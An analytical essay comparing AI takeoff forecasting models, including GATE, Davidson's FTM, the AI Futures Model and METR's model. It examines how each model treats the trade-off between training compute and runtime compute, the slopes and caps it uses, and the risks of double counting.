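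Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that actual compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. If GATE's supply started at 10^28 eFLOP and grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach 10^29 in about a year and a half and 10^34 in about nine years. This is only a rough guide, because the reported growth rates may not correspond to growth in eFLOP.

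Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, noticed that GATE's planner divides all compute between training and runtime, leaving none for the experiments that AI researchers run. Greenblatt thinks experiments currently take more compute than either training or useful inference. Allowing for them would leave fewer digital workers in every row of the table. He also asked whether including inference compute in the model makes any difference. It plainly affects the feasibility of tasks at these settings, but how much it changes the simulated dates is a separate question.

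A digital worker that needs even 10^29 eFLOP a year would be prohibitively expensive at first, but better technology could eventually make it cheap. World output per worker is about $30,000 a year. If hardware loses 30% of its value annually, a digital worker running on $100,000 of hardware would cost the same amount. Getting 10^29 eFLOP a year from that hardware would take a millionfold improvement on 2025 in effective compute per dollar. GATE's default ceilings allow a billionfold improvement, with 10^5 from hardware and 10^4 from software.

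### The extra OOM for overtraining

Epoch AI gets the default cap of 10^5 by taking 4 orders of magnitude, the middle of the range of 2 to 6 in Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 analysis, and adding 1 for undoing overtraining.

For a given amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on less data or a small model on more. Some ratio of data to model size gives the best performance, and developers often call it Chinchilla-optimal, after a DeepMind model. Overtraining means going past that ratio, with a smaller model and more data. This uses more training compute than the model's quality requires, but the smaller model takes less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the compute for each token is roughly proportional to the size of the model.

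*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. The developer can get the same quality from a model with 7 billion parameters by training it on more data. Training then takes more compute, but processing each token takes about half as much, and the total saving is 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17%.

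GATE's minimum runtime requirements assume that developers have already overtrained their models as far as is useful. A developer could instead use the same training compute to train a larger model on less data. The larger model would perform better but need up to ten times as much compute to run, which accounts for the extra order of magnitude. The developer could then give it up to 10,000 times the usual runtime compute for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Together, the two increases multiply runtime compute by up to 10^5, which is GATE's cap.

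GATE's arithmetic is correct, but applying a slope of 2 to all 5 OOMs is doubtful. In the Epoch AI article on allocating compute, overtraining a model with 1.2 OOMs of extra training compute saves 0.7 OOMs of runtime compute. Equivalently, 0.7 OOMs of runtime compute replace 1.2 OOMs of training compute, which is a slope of about 0.6. With GATE's slope, they would replace only 0.35 OOMs, so GATE greatly understates how much training compute runtime compute can replace in this part of the exchange.

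Undoing overtraining may save nothing, depending on what kind of model the AGI training requirement describes. Epoch AI takes the figure of 10^36.5 from Bio Anchors and doesn't adjust it for overtraining. If the figure describes a model trained at the optimal ratio, there is no overtraining to undo. The training saving is then 4 ÷ 2 = 2 OOMs, and every task becomes feasible at 10^34.5. If it describes a heavily overtrained model, undoing the overtraining saves 1.2 OOMs at its own exchange rate and the other techniques save 2, so every task becomes feasible at 10^33.3. The default answer of 10^34 lies between the two, mostly by coincidence.

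GATE's cap assumes that developers stop overtraining and make maximum use of runtime compute at the same time, which would also be an odd choice. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose model size, training data and the number of attempts at each problem together, under a fixed total budget. A larger model uses more compute on every attempt, so the more attempts a developer plans, the stronger the reason to choose a small model. They find that heavy use of runtime compute is a reason to overtrain more. GATE's combination makes sense only if training compute is far scarcer than runtime compute, though that is the situation the exchange is meant for.

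### Numbers that don't match

*GATE* gives somewhat different slopes for the exchange in its main text and its appendix. In the main text, Epoch AI puts the slope at "m ≈ 1-2". In the appendix, the default is 2, the least favourable value in the main text's range, and the range is 1 to 4, which is justified as a factor of two either side of a central estimate of 2. Both passages rely on Villalobos and Atkinson.

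The worked example in the text sets the cap at 100, which is below the permitted minimum of 1,000. The default is 100,000.

The text also states that most single techniques shift compute by 1 to 2 OOMs, and that combinations rarely cover more than "a few OOMs overall". GATE's default of 5 OOMs is hard to reconcile with that, and the top of its range, 7 OOMs, is harder still. The discrepancy seems to arise because the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, 6 OOMs, applies to tasks whose solutions a computer can check with little compute, such as programs with automatic tests. GATE has a single cap for all tasks, so its limit for work that can't be checked automatically, which probably includes much of the hardest work, is based partly on work that can be.

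These choices have a large effect on the training saving, shown here in OOMs for the ends and the middle of Epoch AI's ranges:

| Exchange slope | Cap of 10^3 | Cap of 10^5 | Cap of 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Every task becomes feasible at 10^29.5 eFLOP with the most favourable slope and cap, and at about 10^35.8 with the least favourable. These two parameters therefore create a spread of more than 6 OOMs. The extremes are less dramatic than they look, because with a cap of 10^7 each digital worker would also need 10^31 eFLOP a year to do the hardest task when it first becomes feasible. The most natural reading of the main text is a slope of 1 or 2 and a cap of 2 or 3 OOMs, which would reduce training compute by 1 to 3 OOMs, the same as Davidson's range. The default falls inside this range because the appendix pairs a higher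 cap with a steeper slope.

Two smaller errors affect the calculations above. The setting that fixes the automation threshold is 0.52 in an appendix heading but 0.55 in the table and the reasoning. The ceiling on software efficiency is 10^5 in another heading but 10^4 in the table. Epoch AI's documentation confirms the tables' values for both, and keeps the slope of 2 and the cap of 5 OOMs. According to the same documentation, GATE's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

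### Do larger models cost more to run?

Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, admired it and recommended publication, but he wanted a clearer economic justification for the trade between training and runtime compute. He was puzzled by a statement that once a model is large enough for a complex task, running it on that task can take proportionally less compute. The opposite appears true, since, as Golub pointed out, "inference marginal prices per token are generally highest for the largest models". He suggested that a larger model might solve a problem more directly and so need fewer tokens, although each one costs more, or that the higher prices might partly reflect companies recovering the cost of training. He asked Epoch AI to write the relationship out explicitly.

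His question has different answers for easy and hard tasks. For a task well within the model's abilities, GATE's runtime requirement doesn't depend on the training run. Epoch AI assumes that the frontier model does every task AI can do, and that recognising printed characters takes no more compute when that model is a million times larger. By the 100-to-10 rule of thumb for training and runtime compute, a model from a 10^34 run would use about 50 times as much compute per token as one from a 10^30.6 run. No company would use the larger model to read invoices when the older one is still available, so the equation is reasonable if it describes the model that can do the task with the least compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that smaller models may sometimes be cheaper for simple tasks, and expects the difference to be very modest.

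The relationship Golub asked for would help most on hard tasks. Runtime compute is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and GATE includes only the product. For the hardest task, with a training run 2.5 OOMs short, the same rule of thumb implies that the smaller model uses about 18 times less compute per token than the full-sized one. If it uses 100,000 times the runtime compute in total, it must produce about 1.8 million times as many tokens. That is at least conceivable if the tokens are spread over a huge number of parallel attempts and there is a reliable way to pick the best. If they form a single chain of reasoning, a minute's work would take more than three years at the same speed per token.

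## Simulators that omit the exchange or build it in another way

Unlike the FTM and GATE, most takeoff models treat AI as able to do a task once effective training compute passes a threshold. Runtime compute, if the model includes it, affects only how much of the task AI then does. This amounts to assuming that extra runtime compute can't reduce the training compute a task requires.

How much this matters depends on where the thresholds come from. If modellers base them on what current AI can do, and current AI already reasons at length before it answers, the thresholds reflect part of the training compute that this reasoning saves, even if the modellers didn't intend this.

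### Thresholds that runtime compute can't lower

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, left runtime compute out of its 2025 takeoff simulator. *Pseudocode for the model* describes ten research teams that choose from 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. Each finished experiment multiplies algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute. Higher effective compute speeds up every stage except running the experiment, by amounts the developers set by hand in a schedule. The simulator doesn't represent the compute used by the AI that speeds up the teams, so extra runtime compute can't make a task feasible or add copies of the AI.

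The group's later AI Futures Model does include runtime compute. It divides an AI company's compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and automated coders. For each coding task, with a training threshold E_i, the rule is

labour on the task = human labour + η × runtime compute on the task

where η = 0 if E is below E_i, and η = η_init × (E ÷ E_i)^η_slope otherwise

E is the effective training compute of the best model, and η is the human labour that one unit of runtime compute replaces. Below the threshold, η is zero, so no amount of runtime compute helps. Above it, doubling the runtime compute doubles the work done, and a better model needs less runtime compute for the same task.

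GATE does nearly the opposite. A training run that exceeds a task's requirement saves nothing at runtime, but one that falls short can make up the difference with extra runtime compute. The two rules are mathematically similar, though, because in both the runtime requirement falls as a power of training compute. The AI Futures rule would become GATE's default exchange if each threshold were 2.5 OOMs lower, AI were 100,000 times less efficient when it first crossed the threshold, η_slope were 2, and the improvement stopped at the old threshold. The AI Futures Model would therefore need little new structure to represent the exchange, but it leaves the exchange out because its thresholds mark the point where AI is already cost-effective. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes automated tasks in the AI Futures Model as running somewhat faster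 than human coding from the start.

The group's main milestone includes the same requirement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software engineering staff. A system that could match the engineers only at enormous running cost would not qualify, so AI could have the abilities of an Automated Coder in 2031, but very expensively, and not reach the milestone until 2035.

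One of the group's forecasters has also used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to defend the emphasis on training. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4o levels off at work that takes a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can do work that takes a person more than two hours. In the AI Futures Model, GPT-5 has 4 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, and no practical amount of runtime compute lets GPT-4o match GPT-5 on the harder tasks. This is good evidence against an unlimited exchange. But GATE's defaults predict the same failure, because they let runtime compute replace at most 2.5 OOMs of training compute, and performance levels off at that cap. To support the view that runtime compute saves no training compute, the comparison would need two systems about one OOM apart.

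The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a simpler threshold. They order tasks by complexity, *i*, and let an automation index, *I*, grow exponentially at a fixed rate:

output of task i = capital + labour if i < I

output of task i = labour if i ≥ I

Their preferred measure of complexity is the runtime compute a machine needs to carry out the task. But they justify the index's growth with Moore's law and with the training compute of frontier systems, which had doubled about every six months, so one index stands for both quantities. If complexity means runtime compute, someone with enough hardware should be able to automate a harder task today, but in the model no amount of capital can perform a task above the index. Below the index, one unit of capital does as much as one worker on every task, so a task that takes a million times more computation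 than another needs no more capital. A higher index also doesn't make the old tasks cheaper.

Capital still limits how much work machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so automating more than 82% of tasks adds no output until more capital accumulates. Capital would run short sooner if the harder tasks used more compute.

Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation from Geoffrey Hinton's range of predictions, 20 years away in one scenario and five in another, and then scale the distribution of tasks to fit. Adding an exchange between training and runtime compute to their framework would therefore not change the date unless they also changed their inputs.

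### What a fitted threshold already contains

The same kind of absorption happens less obviously when modellers fit thresholds to data. METR's model, which has eight parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33, is simple enough to show it:

automated share of AI research = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

Here C is physical compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI research, and *v* determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. METR assumes that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026 and works out E_half from that.

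If runtime compute lets every model perform like one with ten times its training compute, the left-hand side in 2026 stays the same, because it comes from observation. The fitted E_half rises tenfold instead, and the forecast doesn't change. A constant training saving that applies equally to all tasks therefore drops out of the model, but a change in the saving affects the forecast. If 1/v is 3, near the middle of METR's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 6 OOMs of effective compute. If the training saving grew by one OOM in the meantime, 5 would be enough.

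Runtime compute has no other role in METR's model. Training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate, so a better algorithm also reduces the compute needed to run AI, but AI labour is never scarce. METR assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so quickly that only the remaining human work limits the pace of research.

The AI Futures Model also fits its thresholds to working systems. Its first version used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a person would take to do the tasks that a given AI can complete. In a later revision in 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Engineers get that uplift from AI with its usual reasoning switched on, so the fit already includes any training compute that the reasoning saves. Revenue is a weaker guide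 because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, a company can earn more by assigning more of its compute to customers without improving its models.

The revision also gives a rough idea of how much the exchange might matter in this setting. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, which is about 21 months away. The full model implies a threshold of 32, but the group thinks the true figure is lower because the model omits a small-scale form of the exchange, in which AI may take over coding tasks while still doing them less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead of 20 delays the milestone by about three and a half months. Both thresholds are guesses, but they suggest that omitting the exchange matters much less in a fitted model than in one with thresholds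 from Bio Anchors.

What a fit leaves out is the training saving that nobody has used yet:

remaining saving = (runtime cap in OOMs − OOMs already in use) ÷ exchange slope

With GATE's default slope of 2 and cap of 10^5, extra runtime compute can reduce the training requirement by at most 2.5 OOMs. If the systems behind the fit already use 1,000 times the normal runtime compute, the threshold already includes 1.5 OOMs of that reduction, and 1 OOM remains. Subtracting the full 2.5 OOMs would count 1.5 of them twice.

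An early 2025 update of the FTM's inputs runs this risk. It kept the FTM's equations and replaced two sets of numbers. One was the growth of effective compute, which the update raised from about 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold. In the updated model, training spending grows by 150% a year, up from 55%, and inputs to software research grow by 140%, up from 18%. With the FTM's returns to research, that growth in research inputs is enough to triple algorithmic efficiency every year.

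The other was the AGI training requirement. The update assumed that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, could automate 2.5% of AI research and had about 10^27 eFLOP of training compute. The FTM has a gap of 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation, which puts the requirement at about 2 × 10^32 eFLOP, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's 10^36. Faster growth alone moves full automation from 2040, the interactive model's date, to late 2034. The lower requirement alone moves it to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028.

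The slope and the cap aren't in the update's list of changed settings, so the exchange presumably kept its old values. But o1 gets much of its ability from reasoning at length, so its performance already reflects extra runtime compute, and the FTM's exchange then lowers the fitted requirement a second time. The update also inferred o1's size from the price of using it. If long reasoning makes o1 expensive to serve, this method counts runtime compute as training compute, which instead makes the requirement too high.

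The double counting can hardly matter for the economy as a whole, because a requirement this low leaves little surplus hardware. By the four-month calculation, the hardware could run 2 billion AGIs. If full automation takes the output of 1 billion, the surplus allows a reduction in training compute of about 0.15 OOMs at a slope of 1, or 0.1 at a slope of 2. For software research, however, the same hardware could run 100,000 AGIs for each of Davidson's 20,000 researchers, which is enough for a reduction of 2.5 OOMs at a slope of 1, or 1.7 at a slope of 2. If the update counts the exchange twice, the error will therefore mainly affect the date of automated AI research.

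The lower requirement is very uncertain. The update's conservative scenario assumes 1% automation today and a gap of 8 OOMs, which raises the requirement back to 10^35 eFLOP and restores much of the surplus.

### Better models as more copies

Some simulations start after AI can already do every relevant task. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, begin with AI that has fully automated AI research at one company. They hold physical compute fixed and let AI improve its own software:

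AI labour = constant × S

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)

S is the level of software, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λα measures how much extra labour speeds up research. At the median values of 0.25 for β and 0.3 for λα, each doubling of S is about 3% quicker than the last, until software nears its limits.

Davidson and Houlden's model builds the exchange into its definition of S, the level of software. S has doubled when the same hardware does as much useful research as twice as many copies would have done before, so the model converts every gain in capability into an equivalent number of copies. It includes neither a step for adding runtime compute nor a test of feasibility.

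Davidson and Houlden get the conversion rate from two effects of doubling training efficiency. The developer can train a model with twice the effective compute, which gives N doublings of output per FLOP of runtime compute. The model also needs less compute to run, by a factor of the square root of 2, which adds half a doubling. Small machine learning experiments suggest a total of 1.7 doublings, and human productivity studies suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, which makes N about 1.5.

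N is therefore the closest thing in their model to an exchange slope, with an extra OOM of training compute worth about 1.5 OOMs of runtime compute. This figure is within the range of 1 to 2 in GATE's main text, but it measures something looser, which is equivalence in the amount of useful work done. A large group of mediocre researchers might produce as much useful work as one excellent researcher and still fail at a problem that only the excellent one can solve. Their conversion has no cap on runtime compute to account for this.

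Ryan Greenblatt separates quantity from quality in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He estimates that 6 OOMs of effective compute would yield 1,000 times as many copies, each working four times as fast, and improve their rank by 8 OOMs. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is one OOM of rank. The gains in copies and speed total 3.6 OOMs, so a better model needs about 0.6 OOMs less runtime compute for each OOM of effective compute, before counting its higher quality. Davidson and Houlden use these numbers to illustrate their results with an example in which 30,000 expert-level AIs working at 30 times human speed become 30 million superintelligent ones working at 120 times human speed.

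Their starting point also leaves room for an exchange. They define AI research as automated when AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. A weaker AI could match the human staff by using that surplus to think for longer. By the formula for the FTM's surplus, such an AI would need about 1.5 OOMs less training compute at a slope of 1, or 1 OOM less at a slope of 2, if the runtime cap allows it. Research would then be fully automated some time before the simulation begins, but no faster than with people. Davidson and Houlden have a variant in which weaker AI gradually speeds up research beforehand, but they tie that speed-up to growing compute, not to longer thinking.

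### Counting the same gain twice

A modeller can count a reasoning technique twice in any of these models. Suppose a new technique lets a model with 100 times the runtime compute do what used to take ten times the training compute. The modeller can enter this as an exchange with a slope of 2, or as algorithmic progress that makes each physical FLOP of training count as ten times as many eFLOP. Entering it both ways turns a gain of 1 OOM into 2. At the pre-takeoff growth rate in Davidson's slides, about 1 OOM a year, the double counting brings full automation forward by an extra year.

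Entering the gain as algorithmic progress also distorts the number of copies. In this example, the FTM and METR's model would show ten times as many copies on the same hardware, when using the technique actually cuts the number to a hundredth, an error of a factor of 1,000. The error is harmless in METR's model, where AI labour is never scarce, but it could be serious in the FTM.

The amount of double counting depends on how people measure algorithmic progress. The FTM update's estimate that it triples every year comes from research on pre-training, which leaves out techniques such as chain of thought. That estimate is therefore compatible with an exchange, even if the update's AGI training requirement isn't. But the update also suggests that o1-style reasoning could raise algorithmic progress to tenfold a year. Anyone who enters that figure in the FTM should switch the exchange off, or at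 least reduce the cap.

Davidson and Houlden count techniques like o1's as software progress. They start from estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, then shorten this to six to allow for improvements made after pre-training. The adjustment adds about 0.2 OOMs a year, so using the faster rate in a model with an exchange could double-count up to one OOM over five years. The true overlap would be smaller, since the adjustment also covers things like fine-tuning, which need no extra runtime compute. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem because they have no separate exchange, provided they account for longer reasoning reducing the number of copies that can run.

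*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between inference that improves a deployed system's performance and inference that a lab uses as part of a more complex training programme. Only the first kind belongs in the exchange between training and runtime compute. The second kind counts as training compute because it helps produce the next model, even though the hardware is running a finished model at the time. For instance, a lab might have a model make thousands of long attempts at a problem and then train it on the successful ones.

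The AI Futures Project now calls using training compute as a single measure of capability "increasingly fraught". By default, its website shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but the model still treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Longer reasoning can raise a benchmark score, and the model treats that improvement as if it came from training. Because the model has no separate exchange between training and runtime compute, it doesn't count the improvement twice, but it also doesn't distinguish a gain that needs little extra runtime compute from one that needs a hundred times the runtime compute.

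In the 2026 revision, software improvements also take effect only with a new training run, which slows takeoff. That requirement is sensible for a better architecture, but a better way to use runtime compute may work with the existing model immediately.

### The models compared

A runtime cap of 1 means that extra runtime compute can't replace any training compute.

| Model | How runtime compute enters | Exchange slope | Runtime cap | Source of values |
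|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | Makes up for a training shortfall; sets number of copies | 1 and 2 in Davidson's examples | Limit applies to the training saving: 1 to 3 OOMs, "possibly more" | Small experiments and judgement |
| FTM with 2025 inputs | As in the FTM | Not among the changes | Not among the changes | AGI requirement fitted to late-2024 AI |
| *GATE* | Makes up for a training shortfall; sets number of digital workers | 2 (range 1 to 4) | 10^5 (range 10^3 to 10^7) | Villalobos and Atkinson, plus 1 OOM for overtraining |
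| AI Futures 2025 simulator | Absent | None | 1 | Hand-written schedule of speed-ups |
| AI Futures Model | Adds labour above the threshold; better models need less | None below the threshold | 1 | Time horizons; from 2026 also uplift and revenue |
| METR | Never scarce | None | 1 | Estimated automation in January 2026 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed hardware; better software counts as more copies | About 1.5, implied | None | Small experiments and productivity studies |
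| Korinek and Suh | Capital does any task below the index at equal cost | None | 1 | Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years |

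## Theoretical arguments for a constant slope and a cap

The FTM and GATE assume a constant slope and a cap, and *GATE* justifies these assumptions with experiments. Whether the assumptions also hold at untested scales depends on how extra runtime compute improves an answer.

### Where a constant slope comes from

Suppose performance rises by a fixed amount each time training compute grows tenfold, and by another fixed amount each time runtime compute does:

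performance = a × log(training compute) + b × log(runtime compute)

Cutting training compute by one OOM lowers performance by a. Each OOM of runtime compute adds b, so making up the loss takes a/b of them:

exchange slope m = a ÷ b

If a model gains 10 points on a test from ten times the training compute and 5 points from ten times the runtime compute, the slope is 2. GATE's capability equation has this form, with a = 1 and b = 1/m.

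The derivation works for any test score that increases with the sum, including an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%, because two systems with the same sum still get the same score. But it requires training and runtime compute to contribute separately to the sum. If better-trained models also get more out of extra runtime, b grows with training compute and the slope falls. A slope measured on today's models would then be too high for the much larger AI systems in a takeoff model.

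A constant slope also fixes the most efficient way to divide compute between training and runtime. Epoch AI derives the share that should go to training, which is m ÷ (m + 1) in this notation. This share is half of all compute at a slope of 1 and two-thirds at a slope of 2, regardless of how large the model is or how much people use it. If the most efficient split changed as models grew, the slope couldn't be constant.

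The cap appears if the runtime term stops growing. In GATE it stops abruptly, but a gradual levelling off seems more likely. Suppose the first tenfold increase in runtime compute adds 5 points and each further one adds half as much as the last, while ten times the training compute still adds 10. Four OOMs of runtime compute then add 9.4 points, and no amount adds more than 10, so the training saving is at most 1 OOM. A modeller who measured a slope of 2 on the first OOM and saw gains up to the fourth would divide 4 by 2 and get a training saving of 2 OOMs, about twice the true figure. Measuring the training saving directly would be safer.

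### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more runtime compute is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The model also needs a reliable check to pick out the right answer. If p is 0.1%, a check that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers will accept about ten bad answers for every good one.

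| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 |

Once p is small, the number of attempts is about 2.3 ÷ p, so a tenfold drop in the success rate takes ten times as many attempts. The slope is therefore constant if the success rate is a power of training compute:

p = constant × (training compute)^s

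Here s is the slope measured in attempts. The slope in FLOP is about 0.5 lower because smaller models use less compute per attempt. By the 100-to-10 rule of thumb, cutting training compute by one OOM cuts compute per attempt by about half an OOM. GATE's slope of 2 then corresponds to an s of 2.5, so cutting training compute tenfold cuts the success rate about 300-fold. If the original model solves a problem 30% of the time, the smaller one solves it about once in a thousand attempts.

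A power law can't hold when success is nearly certain, because no probability exceeds 1. If the success rate per attempt falls from 90% to 50%, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success only rises from one to four. The first part of a training shortfall may therefore take very little runtime compute to cover, even if the slope later settles at 2.

Repeated attempts can also produce the log-linear formula for a whole set of problems. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly over six OOMs, from near certainty down to one in a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly another sixth of the problems, so the score rises linearly with the logarithm of runtime compute. Ten times the training compute multiplies every success rate by 10^s, which has the same effect as making 10^s times as many attempts, so the slope is again s. After a few million attempts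 per problem, the only unsolved problems are those with a success rate of zero, so the score levels off. Both the constant slope and the cap depend on the assumed distribution of success rates.

Long tasks may behave differently. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and the failure rate per step doubles with each tenfold cut in training compute.

| Training shortfall | Failure rate per step | Success rate for the whole task | Attempts for a 90% chance |
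|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 6 |
| 10 times | 2% | 13% | 17 |
| 100 times | 4% | 1.7% | 136 |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 0.024% | 9,600 |
| 10,000 times | 16% | 0.0000027% | 86 million |

The slope, measured in attempts, starts at about 0.5 and roughly doubles with each order of magnitude, reaching about 4. There is no hard cap in this case, but very few people would pay for 86 million attempts.

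If the model can check every step and repeat only the ones that went wrong, it finishes the task in about 120 single-step attempts, even with a 16% failure rate. So how much training compute can be replaced with runtime compute depends on both the model and where in a task checks are available.

### Does the exchange ever stop?

Davidson and the draft's reviewer disagreed about whether, in theory, training and runtime compute can be traded almost without limit or only over about 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives the lower figure without showing the calculation or specifying whether it refers to training or runtime compute. At a slope of 2, 3 OOMs of runtime compute would replace only 1.5 OOMs of training compute.

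The passage the reviewer quotes doesn't explain Davidson's theoretical argument either. One possible basis is the log-linear formula, which contains nothing that would stop the trade between training and runtime compute, but this only extends the assumption of a constant slope.

Search provides a better argument that runtime compute can always replace more training compute, because even random guessing eventually finds any answer of finite length if there is a perfect way to check it. But guessing an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10^470 attempts. At a constant slope of 2, replacing all 36 OOMs of Davidson's AGI training requirement would take only 10^72 times the normal runtime compute. So for blind guessing, at least, the slope must become far steeper at some point.

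A system could also train itself while in use. *GATE* mentions test-time training, in which a model updates its parameters on new data before making a prediction. With enough compute, this could in principle make up for any shortfall in training compute. But if the owner can copy and reuse the updated parameters, the compute is a fixed cost, which makes it training compute under *GATE*'s own distinction. Test-time training would then not show that runtime compute can replace training compute without limit.

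Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* contains a reason to doubt that more runtime compute can always make up for less training compute. In discussing software progress after AGI, he separates improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI from improvements that make it more capable. He expects some progress to let AI do things it couldn't have done before "even with ~arbitrarily long to think". If there are such tasks beyond AGI, there are probably also tasks that AGI can do but weaker AI can't, however long it runs, and for those tasks the exchange has a cap.

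He also assumes that parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other. His best guess is that useful input grows with the number of researchers to the power of two-thirds, so 1,000 researchers contribute as much as 100 would without duplication. If weaker AIs use their runtime compute to work as a larger team, this duplication would raise a slope from 2 to 3. Replacing a given amount of training compute would then take more runtime compute, but there would still be no cap on the exchange. One AI thinking for longer would avoid the duplication, and the reviewer suggests that the serial speed of artificial networks lets them take this exchange further than brains can.

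The reviewer has the better case on the question that matters for takeoff models. Those models need a slope that stays roughly constant, and the arguments for an unlimited exchange don't provide one. The figure of 3 OOMs is much less secure because it depends on the length of the task. The 100-step example becomes impractical after about 3 OOMs of training, but with 10 steps, a model 5 OOMs short would need only 108 attempts.

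### One slope for every task and scale

GATE uses the same slope and cap for every task, but the examples above suggest that both should vary with the length of the task and the checks available. The slope may not be constant even for one technique. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) gives a slope of 1.6 for a form of tree search at low performance, but reports that the trade reverses at higher performance.

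Averaging slopes across tasks doesn't solve this, because full automation requires automating every task. Suppose the runtime cap is 4 OOMs, and half of all tasks have a slope of 1 while the other half have a slope of 4. Using the maximum runtime compute then reduces the training compute required by 4 OOMs for the first group and 1 OOM for the second. If the second group includes the hardest tasks, full automation requires only 1 OOM less training compute, whereas the average slope of 2.5 would imply a reduction of 1.6 OOMs.

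Takeoff duration also changes. If the first 20% of tasks have the slope of 1 and there is enough runtime compute, the training requirement for automating those tasks falls by 4 OOMs, while the requirement for full automation falls by 1. An effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs between the two then grows to 7, and takeoff takes longer. If the slopes are swapped, the gap shrinks to 1 OOM. A model with a uniform slope can't produce either result.

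Hard tasks don't always have steep slopes. The reviewer points out that AI research involves a lot of coding, whose results a computer can sometimes verify, and that benchmarks can measure much of the field's progress. Runtime compute might therefore replace more training in AI research than in the rest of the economy. The FTM already has separate training requirements for research, so giving research its own slope would be a natural extension.

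GATE's documentation cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Runtime compute spent on independent attempts at a problem would largely escape this limit, because the attempts don't have to exchange data. Suppose training runs stop growing at 10^31 FLOP and algorithms reach GATE's ceiling of 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency. The largest run would then reach 10^35 eFLOP, 1.5 OOMs below the AGI training requirement. Runtime compute could cover that shortfall, since GATE's default cap lets it replace up to 2.5 OOMs of training compute. If training runs stop growing at 10^28 FLOP, the shortfall is 4.5 OOMs and runtime compute can't cover it. If data movement limits training in this way, the cap would determine whether full automation happens at all.

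### Algorithms that help training and runtime unequally

The FTM and GATE both assume that better algorithms help training and runtime equally, but real improvements can help one more than the other. Pruning, for example, removes connections from a trained network so that it takes less compute to run. As *GATE* acknowledges, such a technique need not widen the range of tasks AI can do, but it would still count in the model as a larger training run.

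If the slope is 2, a tenfold gain in training efficiency shrinks the shortfall in training compute tenfold and so cuts the runtime requirement a hundredfold. The table shows how much the number of digital workers on fixed hardware increases after a tenfold gain, when the training run uses the same amount of physical compute.

| What becomes ten times more efficient | Task with no training shortfall | Task with a shortfall of more than ten times |
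|---|---|---|
| Training and runtime | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Training only | No change | 100 times |
| Runtime only | 10 times | 10 times |

For a hard task, the models therefore overstate the effect of a training-only improvement by a factor of 10 and the effect of a runtime-only improvement by a factor of 100.

Training and runtime efficiency may still improve at similar rates on average. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites an OpenAI measurement in which the runtime compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. According to the studies cited in *GATE*, the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. These figures are only modest evidence for equal gains because they come from older systems and narrow tests.

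The reviewer also argues that better algorithms sometimes change the slope itself, by raising the power at which performance improves with compute instead of multiplying compute by a constant. The evidence is a comparison by Droppo and Elibol of LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models. The reducible part of the error fell as training compute to the power of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The reviewer calculates that increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make the transformer's advantage about 150 times as large as a constant multiplier implies.

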